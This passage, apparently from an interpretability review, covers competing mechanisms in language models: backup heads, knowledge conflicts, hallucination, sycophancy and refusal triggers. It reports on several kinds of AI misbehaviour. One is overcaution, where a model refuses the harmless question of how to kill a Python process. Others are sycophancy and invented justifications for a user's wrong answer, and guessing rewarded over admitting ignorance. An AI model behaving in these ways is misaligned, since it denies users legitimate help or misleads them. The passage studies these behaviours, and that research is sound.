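Here pₐ and p_b are the circuits' predictions, and ϑ is the weight on pₐ. Training raises ϑ if circuit a gives the correct next state a higher probability than circuit b does. The learning signal that reaches circuit b is proportional to 1 − ϑ, so if ϑ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, that signal falls to a fifth, other things being equal. A small early lead for one circuit can therefore prevent the other from developing, even if the other would have ended up more accurate.

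Two interventions support this account. Slowing learning in the general circuit, without changing how the network computed its predictions, roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the memorising circuit the identity of the rule that had produced each sequence sped up memorisation and raised the threshold about tenfold. Near the original threshold, 64 networks trained on the same 94 rules split into two groups. Some developed the general method fairly quickly, while the others had not done so after 50,000 training steps.

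The upper threshold seems to depend on how many rules the network can store. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns a rule's identity into predictions reduced the threshold by a factor of ten.

### What frequency leaves out

In the 1990 Stroop network, Cohen and colleagues made one pathway stronger by training it more often. The newer experiments support part of that explanation, since a small amount of suitable practice reversed the preference for copying. But every sequence in Singh's main experiment could train both strategies, because either one could solve it. The balance still changed, so the cause can't be that the data allowed one strategy more often than the other. Learning speed and final accuracy explain the result better.

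The table separates the factors that researchers changed in experiments from what they only observed during training.

| Factor | Changed in an experiment | Only observed |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of practice | Practice documents added or left out (Yang and colleagues) | When control shifted during OLMo-2-7B's pretraining |
| Consistency | Labels fixed or reassigned, and matching images identical or different (Singh and colleagues) | How consistently ordinary text rewards copying |
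| Order | Memory training before mixed training (Singh and colleagues), and examples removed after generalisation (Varma and colleagues) | Copying before suppression in Pythia |
| Cost and learning speed | Number of examples (Varma and colleagues), and the speed of each circuit (Gibson and colleagues) | Slow emergence of new combinations in OLMo-2-7B |

The two pathways in the 1990 network also met only at the response units, so practice on one barely changed the other's inner connections. In the newer networks, strategies can share heads, compete for the same parameters or weaken each other's learning signal. Training one mechanism can therefore help or harm another, even if the amount of practice on the other stays the same.

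The experiments on consistency, order and cost all used small networks with artificial tasks. Yang and colleagues changed the training of language models, but compared only a 3% share of practice documents with none, so it is unclear how little practice would have been enough, or whether the influence of copying falls steadily as the share increases.

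## Why adding up contributions can mislead

Mechanisms that shape one another during training can also affect one another when the trained model runs. Within a single run, the components' contributions add up almost exactly to the margin. But when a researcher removes or amplifies one component, later components receive a different input and may contribute different amounts. Adding up effects measured one component at a time can therefore wrongly predict which mechanism controls the output.

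### Copy suppression

L10H7 is one of the two heads in GPT-2 Small that lowered the logits of copied company names in Ortu's experiment. It does much the same in ordinary text, according to McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*. They describe three steps, using the phrase "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier components predict "love" as the next word, because it has already appeared in the text.
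2. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes other words, including the correct "war", more probable.

To test how much of the head's behaviour these steps explain, the researchers kept only its attention to words the model was already predicting strongly and the part of its output that lowered those words' own logits. This reduced version preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

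Suppression corrects an error in "love and war", but it can also work against a right answer. When GPT-2 Small is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", other heads copy "Mary" and L10H7 lowers its logit. The model still predicts "Mary" because copying raises the logit more than L10H7 lowers it. If copying put "Mary" ahead by only 0.5 nats and L10H7 reduced that lead by 0.8, the same head would cause an error.

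Suppression also makes copying look weaker than it is. Suppose copying heads add 2.0 to a word's logit, and a suppressing head responds by subtracting 1.4. If a researcher removes the copying heads, the suppressing head has nothing left to suppress, so its −1.4 disappears too. The logit falls by only 0.6, less than a third of what the copying heads contributed.

### Backup heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found another kind of compensation in the same task. Three heads, called name movers, do most of the copying of "Mary" to the output. When the researchers removed all three, the margin between the two names fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to do the copying. They named the eight most influential of these backup name movers.

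Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a different set of prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They found that removing the name movers reduced the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the increase helped preserve the answer. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

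The two suppressing heads in GPT-2 Small also contribute to the repair, because they have less of a prediction to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the compensation to them. Backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more when that copying stops.

Backup can hide a mechanism's strength, as in this invented example. The table lists each head's contribution to the margin after a researcher removes one or more heads.

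| Removed | Sound head | Backup head | Faulty head | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +3.0 | +0.5 | −2.0 | +1.5 |
| Sound head | 0 | +2.5 | −2.0 | +0.5 |
| Backup head | +3.0 | 0 | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| Faulty head | +3.0 | +0.5 | 0 | +3.5 |
| Sound and backup heads | 0 | 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

Removing the heads one at a time gives the sound head a strength of 1.0, the backup 0.5 and the faulty head 2.0. If these strengths simply added up, the wrong answer would win by 0.5, but in the intact model the right answer wins by 1.5.

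Compensation also occurs in larger models and on factual prompts. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used 1,209 factual prompts to test a seven-billion-parameter model, replacing the output of whole layers with outputs from other prompts. After an attention layer in the middle of the network was disrupted, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit on average. Part of this recovery came from later attention layers, which contributed more, and the rest came from late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit but lowered it less after the disruption.

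Backup must have at least one cause other than dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup develops because of dropout, but McGrath's model showed backup even though it was trained without dropout.

### Compensation and normalisation

Normalisation can restore part of a logit even if no later component changes its output. Removing a head usually makes the final vector smaller, so the model divides it by a smaller number, which magnifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write the change in the correct answer's logit as

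change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

where S and S′ are the normalisation factors before and after the removal. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. It looks as if other components made up for more than half of the loss, but all of the recovery comes from rescaling.

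The margin is much less sensitive to this problem. If the right answer was ahead by 2.0, removing the same head cuts its lead to 1.5, and rescaling raises that only to 1.53. Setting aside any constant bias, rescaling at the last step multiplies every margin by the same positive number, so it can't change which answer is ahead.

Rushing and Nanda measured the logit and estimated that when a head is removed, normalisation makes up for about 30% of its direct effect on average. They treat the figure as rough because compensation varied widely between heads, and even between words for the same head. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the lost effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

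Researchers can separate the two effects by holding the normalisation factors at their original values. When Gong and colleagues did this in the name task, the backup heads kept about 80% of their gain in importance, so most of their response was true compensation.

### Whether backup switches on or was there all along

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that "backup" components respond to the main signal all the time, not just when it fails, and that removing the signal only makes the response visible. They asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the signal for the answer.

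The researchers changed these neurons' activity in steps, from its normal value to the value it had on a matching statement with the opposite answer. A component that switched on after a failure would stay level at first and then rise. A component that always responded to the signal would follow a straight line:

contribution = baseline + γ × signal

The signal is 1 in the normal run, 0 when it no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it is reversed. If γ is negative, the component contributes more to the right answer as the signal weakens.

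This formula can describe both kinds of compensation. With a γ of −1, a suppressing component with a baseline of 0 contributes −1 normally and 0 without the signal. A backup component with a baseline of 1.5 contributes 0.5 normally and 1.5 without the signal. In both cases, removing the signal raises the component's contribution to the margin by 1, without the component switching modes.

Ahmad and colleagues measured how the contributions of 81 later components changed with the signal level. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, and it was negative for 52 of those 68, meaning that their contributions fell as the signal rose. Lines fitted at three signal levels predicted the contributions at intermediate levels with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect also followed a line,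 and all seven slopes were negative.

This is good evidence against a sudden switch for most of these components, though the true-or-false experiment covered only one task and only components whose outputs favoured or opposed words related to truth. The backup heads, which Gong and colleagues describe as dormant, already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and their response grew as the researchers removed more name movers. Both results are compatible with a continuous response.

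If later components respond in the same way to a stronger signal, they will also reduce the effect of amplifying a head. Suppose they offset 70% of any change. Doubling the output of a head that contributes 1.0 would then raise the margin by only 0.3, and a researcher using a method like RASteer could mistake a strong head for a weak one. Ahmad and colleagues only weakened or reversed the signal, so their results don't show that later components offset a stronger one.

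### Heads that change sides

Even without an intervention, a head that supports one answer on some prompts may support the competing answer on others. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) divided heads into memory heads, which support the memorised answer, and context heads, which support the one in the prompt. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) tested whether heads keep these roles when the conflict changes.

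Li and colleagues built ParaConflict, a set of questions about six kinds of fact that Fouilhé and colleagues later used. Each question comes in three versions: with no false statement, with one false sentence, and with a fluent passage supporting the falsehood. In their main analysis, Li and colleagues removed components of Gemma-2b and measured how this changed the probability of each answer to questions about capitals.

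The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the in-context answer's probability when the prompt contained one false sentence.

| Removed head | In-context answer, one sentence | Memorised answer, one sentence | In-context answer, passage | Memorised answer, passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L8H0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| L15H6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| L9H3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
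| L13H5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

Heads L9H3 and L13H5 worked against the false capital when a single sentence stated it, but supported it when a passage did. The false claim was the same in both cases, so a head's role can depend on how the prompt presents the claim.

The effects of whole layers were no more consistent. Removing almost any layer made the memorised answer less probable when the prompt contained no falsehood, but more probable when it contained the passage. None of the 26 layers had a helpful effect in all three versions.

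Li and colleagues also combined interventions that worked individually. With the supporting passage, the unmodified model gave the memorised answer a probability of 0.03. Removing the best head raised this to 0.12 and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it to only 0.14.

Even when contributions to the logits add up, the resulting changes in probability don't, so the first three figures are compatible with simple addition. The fall from 0.24 to 0.14 is harder to explain that way, because removing each head alone helped. Li and colleagues suggest that removing the earlier heads changed what the later ones did.

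They show how this could happen in a simplified model with two layers of one head each. The first head marks each word with the word before it, and the second uses these marks to find and copy the in-context answer. Without the first head, the second can no longer find that answer and recalls the stored fact instead. A researcher who classed both as context heads and removed both would therefore lose the memorised answer as well.

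### Running the model twice

The proposed remedy, JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), fixes the size and direction of every intervention before any of them can affect the others:

1. Use a few example questions to find heads whose amplification or reduction helps in every version of the conflict.
2. Run the model normally and save these heads' outputs.
3. Run it again, adding a positive or negative multiple of each saved output at the corresponding head.

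The table shows how often Gemma-2b gave the correct memorised answer, averaged over the six kinds of fact. The single-run method uses the same approach without the saved outputs.

| Method | No falsehood | One false sentence | Supporting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Single run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| Two runs | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

The large gain from the second run supports the idea that interventions interfere with one another. With different settings, JuICE also made the model rely more on the prompt, raising average accuracy from 45.0% to 66.2% on five datasets where the prompt's answer was correct. But JuICE does not detect when the prompt is wrong, so someone has to decide in advance which source to favour.

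### Addition at the output or gating before it

Two mechanisms can compete by addition, where each contributes its full strength to the output and the larger total wins. They can also compete by gating, where an earlier signal reduces what one of them contributes. The 1990 Stroop network uses both, because attention changes how responsive each pathway is before the response units add the pathways' contributions.

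GPT-2 Small also uses both gating and addition in the name task. Wang and colleagues found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name, "John". This is gating, since it determines which name the later heads copy. The name movers then raise the logit of "Mary" and the suppressing heads lower it, and their contributions add.

Wang and colleagues used this account to write sentences that would cause the model to make errors. They also repeated the correct name, by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The margin fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name above the correct one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" instead of "Mary" had no such effect. These results fit a gate that relies on repetition, though the researchers didn't fully work out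 what happened inside the model on these sentences.

The evidence is less direct for conflicts between facts. In the 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, the logit lens clearly separated the memorised answer from the in-context one only in the second half of the network. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traced conflicts between two stored facts to the last few layers in four models. It tentatively suggests that the circuit the prompt activates most strongly wins. Addition would produce a late separation, but so could a gate in the middle layers.

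*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* offers some evidence of selection. When a prompt contained both the true answer and a false one, GPT-2 XL gave the answer that matched its memory 97.6% of the time. It copied that answer from the prompt instead of retrieving it from memory, so its stored knowledge seems to have influenced which answer it copied.

In Li's simplified model, gating and addition happen within a single head. The head attends to both the in-context answer and the subject of the stored fact, and the memorised answer wins if

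exp(C₂) × C₄ > exp(C₁) × C₃

C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends to the in-context answer and to the subject. C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it promotes the in-context and memorised answers. If C₃ is three times C₄, the memorised answer still wins when C₂ exceeds C₁ by more than about 1.1, because the exponential of 1.1 is about 3. A modest difference in attention can therefore outweigh a much stronger output.

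Measuring each mechanism with and without its rival would help distinguish the two accounts. Suppose a correct mechanism contributes +3.0 and a flawed one contributes −4.0, each measured on prompts that engage it alone. The table shows what each account predicts when a prompt engages both.

| Account | Sound mechanism | Faulty mechanism | Margin | Margin with the sound mechanism scaled by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
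| Addition only | +3.0 | −4.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Gating of the sound mechanism | +0.5 | −4.0 | −3.5 | −3.25 |

If the correct mechanism contributes less when the flawed one is active, the next step is to restore its attention to the pattern it had on the prompt without conflict. If its contribution then returned to the full +3.0, the gate would be in whatever sets that attention. A researcher would need to hold normalisation and the outputs of later components fixed, because rescaling by normalisation or backup by later components could also make the total differ from the sum of the contributions.

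Wang and colleagues ran part of this test on GPT-2 Small. They replaced only the signal that the four earlier heads send to the name movers' attention, using states from sentences with three unrelated names. The name movers then attended more to "John" and less to "Mary", and the margin fell.

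## False answers from models that hold the right one

A language model can give a false answer even when the prompt contains no false statement to copy. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have a correct mechanism that the question did not engage or that other mechanisms outweighed. To show that a model had the right answer but didn't give it, researchers need evidence that it could have given that answer and that something specific prevented it. The right response may also be "I don't know."

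### When a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, decides whether to answer a question about a person. When they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", about someone it had no information on, it wrote "Pickleball". When they asked the same thing in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. The researchers split the model's activity into features and followed the connections between them:

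1. Features that are active in every chat switch on a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default.
2. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. They also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.
3. A name that the model recognises activates "known answer" features, which inhibit both of the other groups.
4. With the default inhibited, features related to the person determine the answer, such as "Basketball" for Michael Jordan.

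The circuit misfired when the researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features. The model declined to answer when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

The researchers tested the circuit by changing the features directly.

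| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess |
| Jordan's sport | Inhibit "known answer" | Sometimes expresses uncertainty |
| Jordan's sport | Activate "unfamiliar name" | Does not decline |
| Karpathy's paper | Strongly inhibit "known answer" | Eventually declines |

Most of these results fit the proposed circuit, but the third does not, and the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. So the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

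In the Karpathy case, the correct mechanism is the one that declines to answer, and it loses because the familiar name gates it. Suppose declining scores 3 and the best guess scores 1. If the familiar name lowers the score for declining by 2.5, the guess wins by 0.5, even though it is no more likely to be true. The experiment shows that the model suppressed its refusal, but not that it had stored the title of a real Karpathy paper and failed to retrieve it.

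Chat training seems to have connected refusals to a signal for familiar names that the model already had. Other researchers found similar signals using tools trained on the activity of a model that had not yet had chat training. Changing these signals in the chat version made it decline questions about people it knew, or invent facts about people it didn't.

### Guessing without an internal contest

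Invented answers can also be explained without competing mechanisms. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that these answers begin as ordinary classification errors. If a model can't tell false statements from true ones, learning to imitate text will lead it to produce some false ones. Most tests then reward guessing, because "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer.

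Suppose a guess has probability p of being right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. If a wrong answer loses k points, guessing earns p − k(1 − p) points on average, which is better than declining only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of one point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of three points, only if it is more than 75% likely. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how existing benchmarks are scored, which they think would do more good than adding new tests for invented answers.

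According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so a model trained on their preferences can earn more reward for making up a plausible answer than for admitting it doesn't know.

Rewards for guessing are the simpler explanation when the model has never learned the fact, as with Batkin's sport. This explanation is also compatible with the familiar-name circuit, since such rewards could be one reason the tendency to decline is too weak. But it doesn't explain why a model would get a question wrong after answering it correctly several times.

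### Telling ignorance from error

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024), Simhi, Herzig and colleagues looked for errors of this kind in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They asked each model every trivia question six times, after three correctly answered examples. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none was, and excluded the rest. They then asked the questions about known facts again with a different introduction.

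| Introduction | Wrong answers to known questions |
|---|---|
| An instruction to be factual and precise | 4–12% |
| A request in the voice of an invented person | 4–13% |
| A story, with typos, about a student who only needs to pass a test | 4–14% |
| Three other questions with wrong answers | 11–24% |

Llama, for example, first said that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox after the instruction to be factual. The instruction itself may not have caused the change, because the first three introductions also came with one example instead of three.

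The researchers then added another instruction to be factual regardless of any issues in the text. This corrected 9–51% of the errors on known questions, depending on the model and introduction, but only 1–3% of those on unknown ones. An instruction can't supply a missing fact, so the corrected answers are good evidence that the models still had a working mechanism.

The reason that mechanism failed is less clear. Simhi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal state whether an answer was right, wrong even though the model knew the right one, or wrong because it didn't. The classifier was 60–70% accurate after the wrong examples and about 50% with the other introductions, compared with 33% by chance. Another classifier could often predict, before the model began to answer, that it would get a question wrong despite knowing the answer. The internal state therefore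 already differs between right and wrong answers at that point, but the classifiers don't show whether something outweighed the stored fact or the prompt failed to activate it.

### Facts that a model recognises but does not produce

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether models store facts that they rarely or never state. They paired each question's right answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the model's internal state. If the probe ranks the answers better than any method based on output probabilities, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

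One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows how Gemma-2-9B scored six candidate answers.

| Candidate | Correct | Probability of producing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | 0.002 |
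| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The output probabilities ranked three pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight. The researchers also asked the model whether each candidate was true and used the probability of "True" as the score, which ranked five pairs correctly.

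The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. On average, the probe's score for knowledge was 40% higher than the best score from methods based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% in Gemma and 14% in Llama-3-8B. On 7.2% of questions, the model never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the correct one a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong candidate.

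Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the right answer to the samples by hand, accuracy reached 32.0%. This suggests that for many questions the model's own samples didn't include the right answer, so a better way of choosing among them could not have helped.

The probe shows that information about correctness is present once the model has read the question together with a proposed answer, but not that the model had computed that answer beforehand. People can likewise recognise a name they couldn't recall. Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of the probe's training data, so the probe is unlikely to have learned the answers itself. But it may still combine information in a way the model never does when it writes an answer, and only an intervention could show that the model uses the information.

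Hidden knowledge is therefore weaker evidence than Simhi's corrected errors that a flawed mechanism overrode a correct one, because the mechanism that should retrieve "Volvo Buses" may not have been active at all.

### Reaching stored facts through written reasoning

If the problem is retrieval, letting the model write more before it answers could help. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of facts they had encoded but could not state directly, compared with 5–15% of facts they had not encoded. Frontier models could recall 10–20% of facts only by writing out their reasoning.

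Reasoning might help by producing more varied answers, or by letting the model derive one fact from others. According to the paper, it more likely helps by improving recall, because each question asked for a single stored fact. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) identified two ways in which reasoning improves recall. The extra tokens give the model more computation, whatever their content, and related facts that the model writes down can lead it to the right one. However, when those written facts were invented, they made a false final answer more likely.

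The benefit also depends on training. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, improved its recall by only 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of questions. Rewarding models for correct answers taught them to recall more of their stored facts.

A missing cue for the correct mechanism explains these results better than a stronger competing mechanism does. The model's reasoning becomes part of the text it answers from, so it can trigger a mechanism that the question alone did not.

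### Where a user's opinion enters

A competing mechanism is easier to identify when a model agrees with a user's wrong opinion, a tendency known as sycophancy. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions that began with a statement such as "I believe the right answer is B", where the stated answer was always wrong. The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. This figure includes questions they would have got wrong anyway, so it overstates how often the opinion displaced a right answer.

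In a logit lens analysis of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the model began to favour the right answer around layers 16 to 19 when the prompt contained no user opinion. When the prompt included a user's wrong opinion, the model came to favour the user's answer at about the same depth and never developed a strong preference for the right one. The opinion therefore seems to stop that preference from forming rather than override it later.

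They also swapped internal states between runs, which reduced agreement in one direction and increased it in the other. But in Llama they swapped the state at layer 32, after the answer had already formed, so the result is weak evidence about how the opinion changed the answer.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that the opinion takes effect earlier than the logit lens suggests. They used only questions that a model answered correctly without an opinion and wrongly with one, and compared three versions of each:

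- **Plain:** the right answer is D, helium, and the model chooses D.
- **Opinion:** the user suggests B, hydrogen, and the model chooses B.
- **Swapped labels:** the user gives no opinion, but helium now has the label B, so the model correctly chooses B.

The model's choice changes from D to B in both of the last two versions, but only the change in the opinion version is an error. The researchers copied the state at the last token from the plain run into each of the others, one layer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B with swapped labels, this restored D only from layer 17 onwards, so the model retrieves its answer there. In the opinion version, copying the state began to restore D around layer 12. Information about the opinion therefore affects the outcome several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

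Early attention heads carry the opinion, and later heads retrieve whichever answer the model will give. In Llama, removing a small set of the early heads eliminated most of the agreement with it but barely affected accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

Removing the opinion's influence was enough to restore right answers without strengthening anything else, which is good evidence that a correct mechanism was present. The same later heads can deliver either answer, which suggests that the two answers don't simply compete by addition at the output.

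*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong et al., 2026) describes a similar mechanism for persuasive passages in four model families. In the Llama-3 model studied, head 24 in layer 17 copies whichever option it attends to. Earlier heads respond to keywords in the passage and redirect head 24's attention to the wrong option. When persuasion works, head 24's output jumps from the correct option to the wrong one, without a gradual loss of confidence.

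Mostly the same early heads carried the user's opinion when Chen and colleagues changed its form. Eight of the ten most influential heads stayed the same when the questions had no answer letters, when the user objected only after the model had answered, and when the user described hydrogen without naming it.

When the user wrote only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", just four of the ten heads were the same. Several of the new heads carried information about the model's original, correct answer, and the researchers infer that these heads suppress it. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also studied models that abandon a correct answer after a user disagrees. The relevant heads attended more to the user's disagreement just before the second answer, and steering these heads reduced the number of reversals.

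*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) did not find that a few heads were responsible. The ten most influential heads together accounted for only 1.6–4.4% of a layer's effect, and some could replace one another, like the backup heads in GPT-2 Small.

### Opinion, expertise or wording

Wang and colleagues found that a user's claimed expertise hardly mattered. Agreement varied by at most 4.4% within any model, whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) found that expertise did matter on medical exam questions. On questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, a wrong hint from a board-certified physician lowered accuracy to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. The same hint from a first-year medical student had almost no effect.

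Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, so the difference probably comes from how they asked.

| | Wang and colleagues | Joswin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 57 academic subjects | Medicine |
| Whose opinion | The user's | Another person's |
| Position | Before the question | After the question |
| Effect of expertise | Very small | Large |

*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that moving an authority's wrong claim from the beginning of the prompt to the end increased agreement in all five models it tested, by up to 9.9 points. Citing several authorities also had more effect than citing one. Wang and colleagues found that wording a claim with "I believe" rather than "they believe" increased agreement by 13.6% on average.

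An opinion alone can therefore change many answers, and expertise can add to its effect. Wang and colleagues attribute their result to models not representing expertise internally, but this can't be true in general, because the same Llama model responded strongly to medical rank. Neither study varied position, speaker and subject separately, so we don't know which of them made expertise matter.

### What happens to the right answer

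Joswin and colleagues argue that the physician's hint erases the right answer from the model. They trained probes on runs without a hint to read the right answer, then applied them to runs where the hint had changed the model's choice. In Gemma, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% in the later layers, below the 25% expected by chance.

If a probe decodes the wrong answer when the model answers wrongly, that is weak evidence that the right answer has been erased. A probe trained on runs where the model answers correctly may learn to decode whichever answer the model is about to give. It would then decode the wrong answer before a wrong output, even if the right answer were still available elsewhere in the model.

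One of the paper's examples is also evidence against erasure. Gemma had to choose the expected urine values for a patient with untreated diabetes. With and without the hint, it correctly reasoned that acidity would be high, bicarbonate low, and ammonium and potassium raised. It chose the matching option when there was no hint, but with the hint it chose the physician's option, whose high bicarbonate contradicts what it had just written.

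*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) gives more direct evidence of a mechanism that opposes agreement with the user. In twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, many of the heads that distinguish true statements from false ones also distinguish right user opinions from wrong ones. Silencing these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81% but barely changed accuracy at judging facts (69% before, 70% after). These heads therefore help the model resist a mistaken user, unlike the heads that Chen and colleagues removed, which push it toward the user's opinion.

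Pandey concludes that sycophantic models detect an error in the prompt and agree with it anyway. But the main comparison is between prompts with correct opinions and prompts with incorrect ones. It doesn't separate runs where the model agreed with an incorrect opinion from runs where it disagreed, so the error signal may have been weaker when the model agreed.

Further training can change the outcome without removing these heads. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with wrong opinions 39% of the time, while Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base model, did so 3.5% of the time. The overlap between the two sets of heads fell only slightly, from 57 of the top 72 to 51. Removing the internal direction that separates wrong opinions from right ones raised agreement by 27 points in the newer model and 10.5 points in the older one. Training seems to have made the model rely more on a signal it already had.

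As the diabetes example shows, a model that holds the right answer can still give a wrong one after writing out its reasoning. Joswin and colleagues also found cases where the model invented a justification for the hinted answer or openly deferred to the physician. The Anthropic researchers found that whether Claude 3.5 Haiku followed a suggested answer depended on whether it could do the calculation. They gave it problems that ended with multiplying an intermediate result by 5, and suggested a final answer. When the intermediate result was the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly, it worked backwards from the suggestion. If the user suggested 4, it reported a cosine of 0.8. When the intermediate result was the square root of 0.64, it calculated 0.8 and reached the right final answer whatever the user suggested.

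## Refusals, harmful habits and reward-seeking as contests between trained behaviours

Training can also give a model competing habits. Developers teach chat models both to answer questions and to refuse dangerous requests. A model trained with rewards may learn to do what the user wants or whatever earns the reward. Strength, context and practice might settle these conflicts as they settle conflicts over facts. But the evidence is harder to interpret, because researchers can see two behaviours compete in a model's output without having found two mechanisms inside it.

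### Refusing a harmless question

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) gives an example in which a safety-trained model refused to answer "How can I kill a Python process?", a common programming question about stopping a program. The model's stated reason was that it is important to handle processes "in a safe and responsible manner". The word "kill" probably caused the refusal, since nothing else in the question suggests harm.

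Context can produce the same refusal in a model without safety training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that Olmo-3-7B-Base, an open model with no chat training, answered the question in all eight attempts, but adding a short cue to the prompt could make it refuse. The model had therefore already learned how to refuse, and the cue affected whether it did.

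Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* how harmless wording can become linked to refusal. Safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals. One such request is for help creating a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as genuine customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the model learns to refuse the whole request, so "can you help me" and "create a video" may also make refusal more likely. The researchers call this harmless wording a refusal trigger.

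To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep everything else. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. They then trained a version of Llama 3 that had rarely refused anything, using the loss

loss = α × (loss on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answering harmless ones)

The model was trained only on refusals when α was 1, while helpful answers to general requests had 80% of the weight when α was 0.2. The table shows how often the model refused the harmless versions.

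| Harmless version of a training request | Before training | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Lightly reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Some details dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Only the general aim kept | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

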